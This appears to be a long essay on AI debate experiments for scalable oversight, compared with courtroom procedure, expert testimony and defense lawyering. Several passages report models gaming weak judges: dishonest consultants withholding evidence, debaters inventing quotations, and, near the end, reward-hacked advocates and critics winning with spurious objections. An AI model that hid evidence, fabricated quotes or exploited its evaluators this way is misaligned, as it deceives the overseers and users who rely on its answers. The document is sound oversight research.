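A judge who can't tell the consultant's right answers from its wrong ones adds nothing to the consultant's accuracy and can easily reduce it. Let *q* be the share of questions the consultant gets right, and let *w* be the share of its answers the judge accepts, which is the same for right and wrong answers. The judge is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so its accuracy is *qw* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*). Suppose the consultant is right 88 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of its answers (an illustrative figure). The judge's accuracy is then about 80 percent, compared with 88 percent if it had accepted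 every answer. A court that reviews an official's conclusions without being able to tell the good ones from the bad has the same problem, because most of the conclusions it rejects will be correct.

In open debate, an opponent argued against the advocate's choice. Judges then rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also some right ones they would otherwise have accepted. On questions with a hidden source, judges were more accurate overall with the open consultant alone. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, while weaker judges did worse in open debate.

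An opponent helps the judge more when the advocate is less reliable. Suppose an advocate is right on 88 of 100 questions, and an opponent helps the judge catch half of the 12 mistakes but also talks the judge out of a tenth of the correct answers. The judge gains six questions and loses almost nine. If the advocate were right on only 70, the judge would gain 15 and lose seven with the same opponent.

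A criminal court might accept the opponent even if it led the court to reject more correct conclusions than mistaken ones. If the first speaker is an official who has concluded that the driver is guilty, catching a mistake prevents a wrongful conviction, while rejecting a correct conclusion lets a guilty driver go. Criminal law treats the wrongful conviction as much worse.

### How reliable a single source would have to be

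The 2023 experiment allows a rough estimate of how often a single source would have to be right to match a debate between people. Judges were right in 74 percent of human consultancies overall, but in only 60 percent of those with a dishonest consultant. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right in about 88 percent of the consultancies with an honest one, because the average of 60 and 88 is 74.

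Now replace the consultant with a source that is right on a share *q* of questions. If judges treat its right and wrong answers as they treated those of the consultants, their accuracy is

0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.60 + 0.28*q*

Setting this equal to human debate's 0.84 gives *q* ≈ 0.86, so the source would have to be right about six times out of seven.

Kenton's consultants chose correctly on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden source. With that figure, the formula gives 84.6 percent, practically the same as the result for debate. The match is partly luck, since the 88 percent comes from an AI model working on different and often shorter texts.

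The break-even figure is also imprecise, because debate's 84 percent accuracy comes from only 154 human debates and has a standard error of about three percentage points. If debate's true accuracy were 81 percent, the break-even would be 75 percent, and if it were 87 percent, the break-even would be 96 percent.

The calculation assumes that judges' trust stays fixed, which it probably would not. The judges in New York knew that a consultant was as likely to be wrong as right. If they had been told that a source was usually right, they would have believed it more often, including when it was wrong. If they believed it every time, their accuracy would equal the source's, and the break-even point would be 84 percent. If they accepted 95 percent of its right answers and still caught 40 percent of its wrong ones, the break-even point would be 80 percent. Greater trust therefore does not move the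 break-even point very far, but it matters much more for sources well above or below that point. With a source that is right 95 percent of the time, judges would reach about 87 percent accuracy at their original level of trust and 95 percent with complete trust. With a source that is right 70 percent of the time, complete trust would cut their accuracy from about 80 percent to 70.

A sincere source's mistakes may also be harder to catch than a dishonest consultant's lies. Kenton's judges caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in ordinary consultancy, probably because the questions the advocate got wrong were harder than average. If judges caught only 40 percent of the mistakes and still accepted 88 percent of the right answers, the break-even would rise to 92 percent. But an honestly mistaken investigator has no reason to hide the passage that would prove the mistake, and hiding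 such passages was the main way dishonest consultants won.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people with a source of roughly this kind. They gave 192 online participants difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. Participants knew that the model was right more often than not, and could question it freely. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made participants more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall, a result similar to Kenton's for open debate. In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

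For the questions that Michael and colleagues used, a neutral reader would probably have done better than the debaters. Even on the wider pool of hard questions from which these were drawn, people who read the story without a time limit were right 89 percent of the time. A judge who could have asked one of these readers, and had good reason to believe the answer, would have had little use for a debate. Real investigations are harder because the official must find the evidence as well as read it. Nobody knows whether officials are right more or less often than six times out of seven.

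### Criticism of consultancy as a benchmark

Kenton and colleagues conceded that consultancy is probably easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) go further in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They argue that showing debate beats consultancy amounts to showing that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time. They consider this worth knowing, but of no help in finding the best protocol.

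They do not think open consultancy solves the problem, and they explain why with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some school mathematics problems, it chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score better than any protocol with a weak judge, even though it involves no checking. The legal equivalent would be a court that convicts everyone the police recommend convicting. If the police were usually right, the court's verdicts would usually be right too, at least at first. But the police are careful partly because they expect a court to examine their work, and the early results would not show what happened once they stopped expecting that.

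Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better an advocate does by arguing for the truth. They run the protocol once with an advocate for the true answer and once with an advocate for the false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the advocate is defending. The "agent score difference" is

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

If the judge believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by about 0.29. The probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate sessions.

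The New York results allow a crude version of this comparison, using the share of judges persuaded in place of the probabilities. An honest consultant persuaded about 88 percent of judges and a dishonest one 40 percent, a difference of 0.79 in natural logs. In debate, the honest side won 84 percent of the time and the dishonest side 16 percent, a difference of 1.66. Debate thus rewarded honesty more than consultancy did, and this comparison does not depend on how often the consultant is wrong. It answers the part of the criticism that concerns an advocate's incentives. A litigant also wants to know how often the court will be right, and that still depends on how reliable the single source is.

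Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran their own small experiment, with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, and debate again had the highest score. Consultancy scored lower than a single written argument that the judge could not question, and lower even than having no advocate. They infer that conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. That may be true mainly of weak AI judges, since some of the human judges in New York got the missing evidence from a dishonest consultant by asking for it.

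### Whether neutrality can be taken for granted

Michael and colleagues explained why they did not pursue the inquisitorial alternative. An AI system could serve as a neutral magistrate only if its developers could reward it for seeking the truth. Debate is meant to solve the problem of how to do that, so proposing a neutral AI magistrate assumes the problem is already solved. The argument is convincing for systems that know much more than the people rating them, because a rater who cannot recognize a false answer may reward it. It does not imply that AI models are usually dishonest. Kenton's advocates and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly chose correct answers, but a developer who relied on this would be trusting the models without being able to check them.

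The argument is weaker for human officials. A legal system can recruit people who already have a conscience and a professional reputation, and it can give them no stake in who wins. Kötz's experience suggests that just removing the client makes a considerable difference to an expert. In Germany, according to Bohlander, a court-appointed expert who turns out to have been partisan can also lose their payment and may face contempt proceedings.

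Some of the difficulty remains, because the people who supervise officials usually cannot see the truth either and have to judge them by something else. Bohlander describes a trial judge who dismissed a claim after the plaintiff's crucial witness testified that he knew nothing about the case. The appeals court sent the case back because the judge should have asked the witness again, more thoroughly, whether he really knew nothing. Appeals courts also reversed judges who excluded late evidence without giving the parties every warning, so, to avoid reversals, most judges let cases drag on for as long as the parties had something to add. This may have made their judgments more accurate or merely slower, and the appeals courts had no direct way to tell which.

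Honesty would not be enough in any case. Kenton's open consultants believed their answers and convinced the judge just as well when they were wrong as when they were right. An official with no stake in the outcome can make the same kind of mistake, and someone else has to notice it. In a German civil court, the parties' lawyers can do this by nominating a witness the judge had not thought of or asking a question the judge left out, as long as they do not annoy the judge.

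## Hearing both sides and hearing them answer each other

A lawyer in a German court who asks a question the judge left out is responding to evidence the court has already heard, rather than presenting a separate case. In an adversarial trial, each side presents its own case and also answers the other's through cross-examination, rebuttal evidence and argument. The debates between people at New York University also combined the two, so their ten-point advantage over consultancy could have come from hearing both cases or from hearing each side answer the other.

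Lawyers who defend adversarial trials usually credit each side's chance to answer the other. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the standard American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." If each side in the traffic-light case had to submit a sealed file without seeing the other's, the jury would read a pedestrian's statement that the light was red and a passenger's statement that it was green. It would not learn that the pedestrian was looking into the sun, because he had no reason to mention it and the defense lawyer could not ask him. The jury also could not conclude anything from the defense's failure to contest his account, because the defense never saw it.

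If two sealed files worked nearly as well as a trial, though, courts could save a great deal of time and money.

### Removing the replies

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael came close to testing the sealed files in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The questions were again about short stories that the judge could not read, but language models filled every role. Besides debate and ordinary consultancy, the researchers designed two protocols in which the judge gets both sides but the advocates don't answer each other. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge scores a case for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads the two cases together, but neither advocate has seen the other's. The advocates know both possible answers, so they can attack the one they oppose, but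 not the particular argument made for it.

Without further training, GPT-4 Turbo would have been a judge that made consultancy look worse than it is. It agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time, although only half of them were right. The researchers therefore trained it on about 1,600 transcripts of earlier debates and consultancies, using the verdicts and confidence levels of the people who had judged them.

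The advocates were copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained it first on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters and then through debates against itself. At each turn one debater wrote two speeches, the debate continued separately from each, and the judge's confidence at the end showed which speech had worked better. Training made the model more likely to produce speeches like the better one. The researchers trained consultants in the same way but without an opponent. Neither kind of advocate was rewarded for being correct.

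| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case, for the correct answer half of the time | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both cases, with second speeches written after seeing the other side's first | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

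Debate beat single consultancy by nine points. Four of those points came from giving the judge a case for each answer, and three more came from letting it compare the cases side by side. The debaters' replies to each other contributed at most the remaining two, or 22 percent of the gain.

Even that is probably too high, because the debaters had practiced against a rival and the consultants had not. Arnesen and colleagues also ran one-speech debates, in which nobody could reply and the judge saw exactly what it would see in double consultancy. Judges decided these as accurately as the two-speech debates. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with speeches by debaters than with speeches by consultants, and the difference was statistically significant at every stage but the last. Practicing against a rival seems to have improved what the advocates said even when they could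 not answer that rival.

Replies may matter more on hard questions. The researchers counted a question as hard if the debate model, before its practice debates, chose to defend the wrong answer, which happened about a third of the time. Double consultancy did about as well as debate on the easier questions but was 3.7 points behind on the harder ones, a gap equal to 41 percent of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy. Differences in training could explain some of this gap too. But if the gap is real, it matters for courts, because many of the easier cases never reach trial.

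Double consultancy also failed to improve as the advocates became more skilled. During training, debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted, and judges' accuracy rose by four points. Consultants became more persuasive too, but they repeated themselves more, and judges' accuracy showed no upward trend in any of the three consultancy protocols. This isn't quite a fair test of double consultancy, because its advocates had trained to persuade a judge who would hear nobody else, whereas a lawyer preparing a sealed file would know that the other side was preparing one too.

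The replies may have been too weak to help. In one debate about why a family was traveling, one model argued that they were missionaries and the other that they wanted to make money. Each began its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. If debaters make this accusation whether or not the other side is right, the judge can learn nothing from it. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the debaters had failed to refute each other properly or the judge had failed to use the refutations.

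### Rounds of argument and the judge's questions

Experiments with larger models have also found little benefit from longer exchanges. In their 2024 experiments with Gemini advocates, Kenton and colleagues cut debates and consultancies from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on judges' accuracy. Whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or took turns also made no detectable difference, even though taking turns gave the second speaker the last word, which lawyers care a great deal about.

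Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates of up to six rounds between GPT-4 Turbo models about stories the judge could not read. AI judges did best after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, became considerably less accurate, while GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed high. When judges could comment and ask questions between rounds, human judges were exactly as accurate as when they could not, and AI judges were less accurate.

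In consultancy, by contrast, AI judges became more accurate as the rounds continued. Khan and colleagues think asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. A judge's questions may therefore be more useful when there is no opponent to ask them.

More argument may have added little because the judges relied mainly on evidence. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations. AI judges were more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they also saw the arguments, which suggests that the arguments helped the dishonest side more. In debates that human judges judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67 percent of cases and had failed to answer the opponent adequately in 26 percent.

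Judges in the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, who could look at the story for a few minutes, answered each question twice, so the experiment directly measures what replies add. When the researchers strongly rewarded caution, the share of correct answers rose from 60.6 percent after the original arguments to 64.7 percent after the counter-arguments. But it rose almost as much, from 63.3 to 66.7 percent, among judges who saw quotations without arguments. With the weaker reward for caution, the share changed by less than one percentage point in both groups.

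The main evidence on the other side comes from the debates that judges decided wrongly in the study by Michael and colleagues. In a quarter of these debates, the judge stopped before any reply. In another 8 percent, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to wait at least one more round in both situations. The honest debater failed to respond to the opponent in 21 percent of the wrongly decided debates.

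These percentages come from only 24 debates, so a quarter is six debates. It is also unclear how many judges stopped just as early and were right. If a quarter of the correct decisions also came after one round, stopping early would not be associated with error.

Even if all six judges would have changed their minds after a reply, that would be consistent with the experiments that found no average benefit. Suppose that in 100 debates, replies would lead six judges to correct a wrong answer and six others to abandon a right one. Average accuracy would stay the same, but a researcher who read only the transcripts of judges who stopped early and got it wrong would see the first group and miss the second, whose members were right when they stopped. A longer exchange also gives a dishonest advocate another chance to speak.

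None of these experiments randomly assigned people who could not read the story to hear either one round or several, which would be the obvious way to test whether replies help them. People may use replies better than AI judges do. None of the human judges Khan and colleagues surveyed said they usually decided after the first round, and 44 percent thought more than three rounds would be useful.

### Which replies help

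Another explanation is that most of the benefit comes from one well-aimed reply. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model wrote a computer program or solved a visual logic puzzle. Another model, the critic, studied the solution and argued that it was right or wrong. A weaker model then judged the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's score for three of the five pairs of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs. Removing everything the two advocates said after their opening statements had no measurable effect.

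The critic had read the solution before it wrote its opening, so this result is not clear evidence against replies. It could point to an input on which the program failed, which no advocate could have done without seeing the program. In the short-story debates, both advocates knew the two possible answers from the start and could anticipate most of what the other would say, which probably explains why double consultancy lost so little. If so, a chance to reply is most valuable when a party cannot predict what the other side will present. A defense lawyer who first hears the pedestrian's account in the courtroom depends entirely on cross-examination, while one who read the pedestrian's statement weeks before trial can visit the crossing and bring a photograph of the low sun.

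The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues suggested that advocates may also need training before they can make good use of a further turn. Several of the same researchers later tested such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted. With a critic trying to expose the model's mistakes, the judge remained reliable for much longer. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but letting the model answer the critic made up for this.

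That benefit depended on a strict limit on length. In early tests without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether the solution was right or wrong, because length swayed the judge. The researchers got good results by limiting criticisms and rebuttals to 150 words, although they acknowledge that this also stops a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Court judges who limit the time for cross-examination face the same trade-off.

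These replies are still a poor substitute for cross-examination. A debater can only argue about a text that already exists, much as a lawyer does in a closing speech, whereas a cross-examiner can create new evidence. If the pedestrian admits that the sun was in his eyes, the jury has learned something that was in neither side's file. The experiments therefore suggest that courts could shorten the lawyers' arguments without losing much accuracy, but they provide very little evidence about what would happen if courts stopped lawyers from questioning each other's witnesses.

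### Experts who settle their own disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate, in which advocates answer each other to win, with a discussion in which they try to agree. They gave graduate-level multiple-choice questions to pairs of AI models and kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the models identified the point their disagreement depended on, reconsidered how confident they were, and could each keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed, or after five turns. A weaker model then read the discussion and chose an answer.

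The judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after collaboration, 49.2 percent after debate, and 19.6 percent without any help. Collaboration's advantage over debate was 12.9 percentage points overall, but it averaged 21.3 points with one pair of experts and 4.3 with the other. When the researchers tested judges of different ability with the second pair, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but was about three points worse for stronger ones.

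Judges did no better than chance in debate here, as one expert in each pair was right and a coin toss would have picked that expert half of the time. Jiang and colleagues also tested double consultancy, in which judges read two separate explanations. Those judges scored 57.0 percent, nearly eight points more than in debate, so hearing the experts attack each other apparently left them worse off. The judges were weak models facing questions far beyond them, and there was no hidden text from which an expert could quote a decisive passage, so they had little to go on except how convincing each side sounded.

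Collaboration helped mainly by taking the decision away from the judge. The experts agreed in about 98 percent of cases, and GPT-4o mini, one of the two judges, then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy was therefore almost the same as the share of cases in which the experts agreed on the correct answer. Judging the remaining disagreements perfectly would have raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point compared with deciding them by coin toss. The method therefore suits weak judges but offers little protection when the experts are wrong.

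On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on the wrong answer so often that judges scored only about 38 percent after collaboration, compared with about 57 percent in double consultancy. GPT-4o changed its answer 86 percent of the times it could have kept it, and moved away from the truth in more than a third of them. Because it changed its answer so often, the result of the discussions depended mostly on Claude. Always following the better expert in each pair would have given 64.6 percent, slightly more than collaboration did, though a real judge would not know which expert was better. The researchers also assumed that both experts were honest.

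Some courts already ask opposing experts to do something similar. In England, a civil court can order them to meet, try to agree, and write a joint statement listing what they agree on, what they still dispute and why. Australian courts developed a practice, informally called "hot-tubbing," in which experts testify together in a discussion led by the judge and can question each other. Two engineers in the traffic-light case might agree on how the signal's timer worked and leave the court to decide only whether its clock was accurate.

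Most of the evidence on these practices is participants' opinions. In 2012 the legal scholar Hazel Genn evaluated a small pilot in Manchester and found that judges, lawyers and experts were mostly positive about joint testimony. Their opinions are a good reason to think it saves time and makes technical evidence easier to follow, but people can be satisfied with a procedure that leads them to the wrong answer. GPT-4o mini accepted the experts' mistaken agreements as readily as their correct ones.

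In English procedure, an agreement between experts does not bind the parties unless they consent, a safeguard that the AI experiment lacked. A lawyer who thinks an expert gave way too easily can still contest the point. But what the experts said at their meeting cannot normally be mentioned at trial, so the court may not hear why one of them changed position. It can still compare the joint statement with the reports each expert wrote beforehand. If one expert abandoned a firm opinion and the joint statement gives no reason, the court should give their agreement little more weight than it would give the other expert's opinion alone.

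## Persuasive advocates and unequal advocates

When two experts disagree, the more forceful one may persuade the other to accept the wrong answer. Lawyers similarly worry that a trial's verdict may depend on who has the better lawyer instead of on the facts. A driver who ran a red light might win because his lawyer rattled an honest witness, or because the other driver's lawyer never visited the crossing. *The Lawyer Does Make a Difference*, a commentary on the Canadian legal website Slaw, notes that practising lawyers take the importance of their own talents for granted, while public policy tends to treat justice as a matter of providing "a lawyer."

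Sometimes both sides hire better lawyers, as two large companies in a patent dispute usually do, and sometimes only one side does. Frankel thought lawyers could mislead a jury even when they were evenly matched, whereas Findley objected mainly to the mismatch between prosecutors and poor defendants' lawyers. The experiments with AI advocates are fairly encouraging when the advocates are evenly matched but discouraging when they are not.

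### When both advocates improve

The main evidence on evenly matched advocates comes from 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues. The researchers used science fiction stories from the same collection that Michael and colleagues had used, and chose questions in much the same way. Language models argued for three rounds before a judge who again could not see the story. Debaters had up to 150 words per round and consultants up to 300. Software checked each quotation against the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

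The researchers selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30 for tending to agree with the others and explaining their decisions well. In the final test, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, and nobody told them whether they were right.

| Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges gained ten points from the second advocate, the same as in the 2023 experiment with human debaters. Their most common mistake in consultancy was also the same. They failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74 percent of the consultancies they got wrong.

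The 22-point gain among AI judges probably makes consultancy look worse than it is. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers behind a follow-up study, Khan's AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90 percent of the time. When half of the consultants are dishonest, a judge that does this can be right at most 60 percent of the time. If it accepts 90 out of 100 consultants, at least 40 of those it accepts are dishonest.

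Khan and colleagues then varied the advocates' skill. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model, which could not see the story either, picked the one most likely to persuade. Some debaters instead revised their arguments after reading a critique. Neither method used the correct answers. The researchers made 20 debaters from four language models and ran a tournament of 40 matches, in which each pair argued both sides of 291 questions. They used the results to give each debater an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players.

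Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judges chose correctly more often when the debaters had higher ratings. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers because their developers had trained them to be honest, so the search for more persuasive versions mostly improved their arguments for wrong answers. In a debate, the same search also improved the opponent who was exposing those arguments.

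In a smaller test, human judges were also less accurate with debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 than they had been with debates by the more persuasive GPT-4 Turbo, although the questions were different. Their accuracy was similar for the two weaker models even though AI judges had rated those models 139 points apart, so people and AI judges may find different things persuasive.

In these experiments, debaters became more persuasive partly by presenting better evidence. The stronger debaters used longer genuine quotations from the story, while the weaker ones more often invented quotations. A win rate doesn't show whether a lawyer won by finding a witness, which helps the jury, or by being likable, which doesn't. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. When they removed quotations and left only arguments, judges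 became less accurate.

Some of the truth's advantage may also have come from the models' reluctance to lie. Debaters with the wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when instructed not to. The researchers reduced these concessions by choosing more plausible wrong answers and rewriting the instructions, but did not eliminate them. Few lawyers would concede a client's case during a closing speech, so the truth's advantage could be smaller in court.

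Kenton and colleagues found a weaker trend in 2024, when they ran a similar comparison with five debaters on a wider range of subjects. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer. When the debaters had a source that the judge could not see, more persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate judgments. On the other questions, the debaters' ratings differed little, and so did the judges' accuracy. Letting Gemini 1.5 Pro choose the best of four arguments raised its rating but did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Khan's result might not carry over reliably to other subjects.

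In an earlier experiment, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to write opening statements about the same kind of story, rewarding them according to how strongly the judge favored their answer. The debaters became more persuasive, but when equally matched debaters faced each other, their rating had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. Accuracy did rise from 73.1 to 77.7 percent as the judge learned from the correct answers to other questions.

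Arnesen and colleagues measured a four-point gain when they trained debaters against each other, so the benefit of two better advocates probably lies between zero and several percentage points, at least when the judge depends on them for evidence. Frankel's criticism would predict that evenly matched debaters mislead the judge more often as they become more persuasive, but none of these experiments found this. Unlike lawyers, though, the debaters could not coach witnesses or withhold documents from each other.

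### When only one advocate improves

Khan's accuracy figures of 76 and 88 percent, like most in AI debate research, come from debates between two copies of the same model. They measure how often judges choose the correct answer when neither side has the better advocate.

The formula behind Elo ratings shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the rating of the advocate for the true answer minus the rating of the advocate for the false one, including whatever advantage the truth gives. The probability that the true side wins is

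1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Suppose having the true answer is worth 100 points. If the advocates are equally skilled, *d* is 100 and the true side wins 64 percent of the time. If the advocate for the false answer is 200 points stronger, *d* falls to −100 and the true side wins 36 percent of the time.

| Skill of the advocates | *d* | True side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 64% |
| False side 100 points stronger | 0 | 50% |
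| False side 200 points stronger | −100 | 36% |
| True side 200 points stronger | 300 | 85% |

If chance decides which side gets the advocate who is 200 points stronger, the true side wins 85 percent of the time when it has the stronger advocate and 36 percent when it has the weaker one, or about 60 percent overall. That is only four percentage points below the result for equal advocates. A court system could therefore have respectable overall accuracy even if people with a true case and the weaker lawyer usually lost.

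The same formula can convert a judge's accuracy in debates between equally skilled debaters into a rating advantage for the one defending the truth. The AI judges' 76 percent corresponds to about 200 points, and the human judges' 88 percent to about 350. If the opponent were stronger by that amount, the judge would be right only about half the time. AI judges rated the best version of GPT-3.5 about 200 points below a strong version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the formula predicts that GPT-3.5 would win about half its debates if it defended the truth against GPT-4 Turbo. It might have done worse, because weaker debaters gained less from having the truth on their side.

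Khan and colleagues did not report how accurate judges were in the uneven matches, but the published win rates put an upper limit on it. In the most one-sided match, a version of Claude 2.1 beat the plainest version of GPT-3.5 in 86.5 percent of debates. Each model argued for the true answer in half of the debates. Even if Claude won every debate in which it was right, it must also have won at least 73 percent of those in which it was wrong, so the judge chose correctly in at most 27 percent of that second group.

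Radhakrishnan measured judge accuracy in uneven matches and found it "quite seriously impacted" by differences in the debaters' ratings. The judge with the most training was notably less affected but still had clear room for improvement.

An advocate can also be too weak to help. Elasky and colleagues found in their experiment with programs and logic puzzles that a critic improved the judge's decisions only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic made no difference in two pairings of models, where it and the judge were about equally good at this. The judge also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. The study had only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis. If it holds in court, a defense lawyer who has investigated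 nothing may be of little use to the jury, and could do harm if jurors assume that someone has tested the prosecution's case.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

A lawyer's effect is hard to measure in real cases because defendants with more money or better cases may get better lawyers. Philadelphia's system for assigning murder cases came close to an experiment. The Innocence Project's *New Report on Indigent Defense Examines Philadelphia Homicide Verdicts* (2013) reports that, from April 1993, the city gave every fifth murder case to the Defender Association, an office of public defenders, and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. A defendant's place in the sequence has nothing to do with guilt, so the two groups should have been alike apart from their lawyers.

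*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared outcomes for defendants who could not afford a lawyer. Public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19 percent, the probability of a life sentence by 62 percent, and the expected time in prison by 24 percent. The total number of charges that led to conviction did not differ, so some of the public defenders' clients were probably convicted of a lesser crime rather than acquitted.

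To find out why, Anderson and Heaton interviewed judges, public defenders and court-appointed lawyers. The interviews suggested that appointed lawyers in Philadelphia were less likely to prepare their cases as well as public defenders did. The reasons included conflicts of interest, the pay for lawyers, investigators and experts, and the appointed lawyers' relative isolation. The difference therefore seems to have come at least partly from preparation, not just courtroom performance.

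The study is good evidence that the lawyer changes the result, but it can't show which lawyers produced more accurate results. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 defendants with appointed lawyers were convicted of murder. A 19 percent reduction would mean about 11 fewer convictions per 100 among the public defenders' clients. The conviction rates would be the same whether all 11 were innocent of murder, and the public defenders prevented 11 mistakes, or all 11 were guilty, and they caused 11.

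The figures imply that some verdicts were wrong. Random assignment should give both groups about the same share of murderers, so conviction rates of 60 per 100 defendants in one group and 49 in the other cannot both be right. However many murderers there were, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 11 per 100 defendants.

A better defense lawyer could even make a court less accurate overall while protecting more innocent people. Take the Elo example again, and suppose that the prosecutor is 200 points stronger than the defense lawyer and that 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. Courts would convict 85 percent of the guilty and acquit 36 percent of the innocent, which gives about 75 correct verdicts and 13 wrongful convictions. With a defense lawyer as good as the prosecutor, the true side would win 64 percent of the time whoever was guilty. Correct verdicts would fall to 64, and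 wrongful convictions to about seven. In this example, equality improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 57 percent of defendants are guilty. (Real jurors might convict less readily than this, since the law tells them to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt.)

If the truth gains more when both advocates are good, as in Khan's tournament, better defense lawyers need not reduce accuracy so much. Suppose that raising the defense lawyer to the prosecutor's level also doubled the truth's advantage, from 100 to 200 points. The true side would then win 76 percent of the time, so 76 of the 100 verdicts would be correct, about as many as before, and only about five would be wrongful convictions. Kenton's weaker results make a gain this large doubtful, but the case for better defense lawyers still holds for anyone who thinks convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a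 guilty one.

### Training advocates to win

Lawyers spend years learning what persuades judges and juries, but an AI model can get similar practice in a single training run. Researchers can use this to study what advocates learn when they are rewarded only for winning.

One danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the mistakes of whoever scores its work instead of doing the work better. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, produced a simple version without any training. They had a model write up to 20 solutions to a programming problem and submit the one that a judge was most likely to accept. Without an opponent, this made the judge accept more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic removed the effect, and letting the model answer the critic raised accuracy further. Making the critic more persuasive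 as well produced small gains that were not statistically significant. The experiment used ten problems.

Accuracy did not suffer in this experiment when only one side became more persuasive, perhaps because the model could choose its own solution and finding a correct one was a good way to win. The result therefore need not conflict with the evidence about unequal advocates. Khan's debaters had to defend the answer they were given, and lawyers are similarly limited because they cannot change what their clients did.

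In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned mathematics by persuading a weaker judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and then held steady when it faced a critic, but peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined without one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The critic's more important benefit was probably the stability, since someone who does not know the correct answers cannot tell when to stop the training.

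One version of the critic, however, was instructed to confirm correct solutions and attack only real flaws, but was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and had begun to quibble about the wording of problems. A critic instructed simply to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way. With an even weaker judge, the critic also invented quotations, and the judge often believed it.

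Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless the designers restrict the debaters. They contrast their findings with those of a study by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues enforced their own remedy, the word limit, by reducing the critic's reward when it wrote too much, but they set no penalty for breaking the instruction to be honest.

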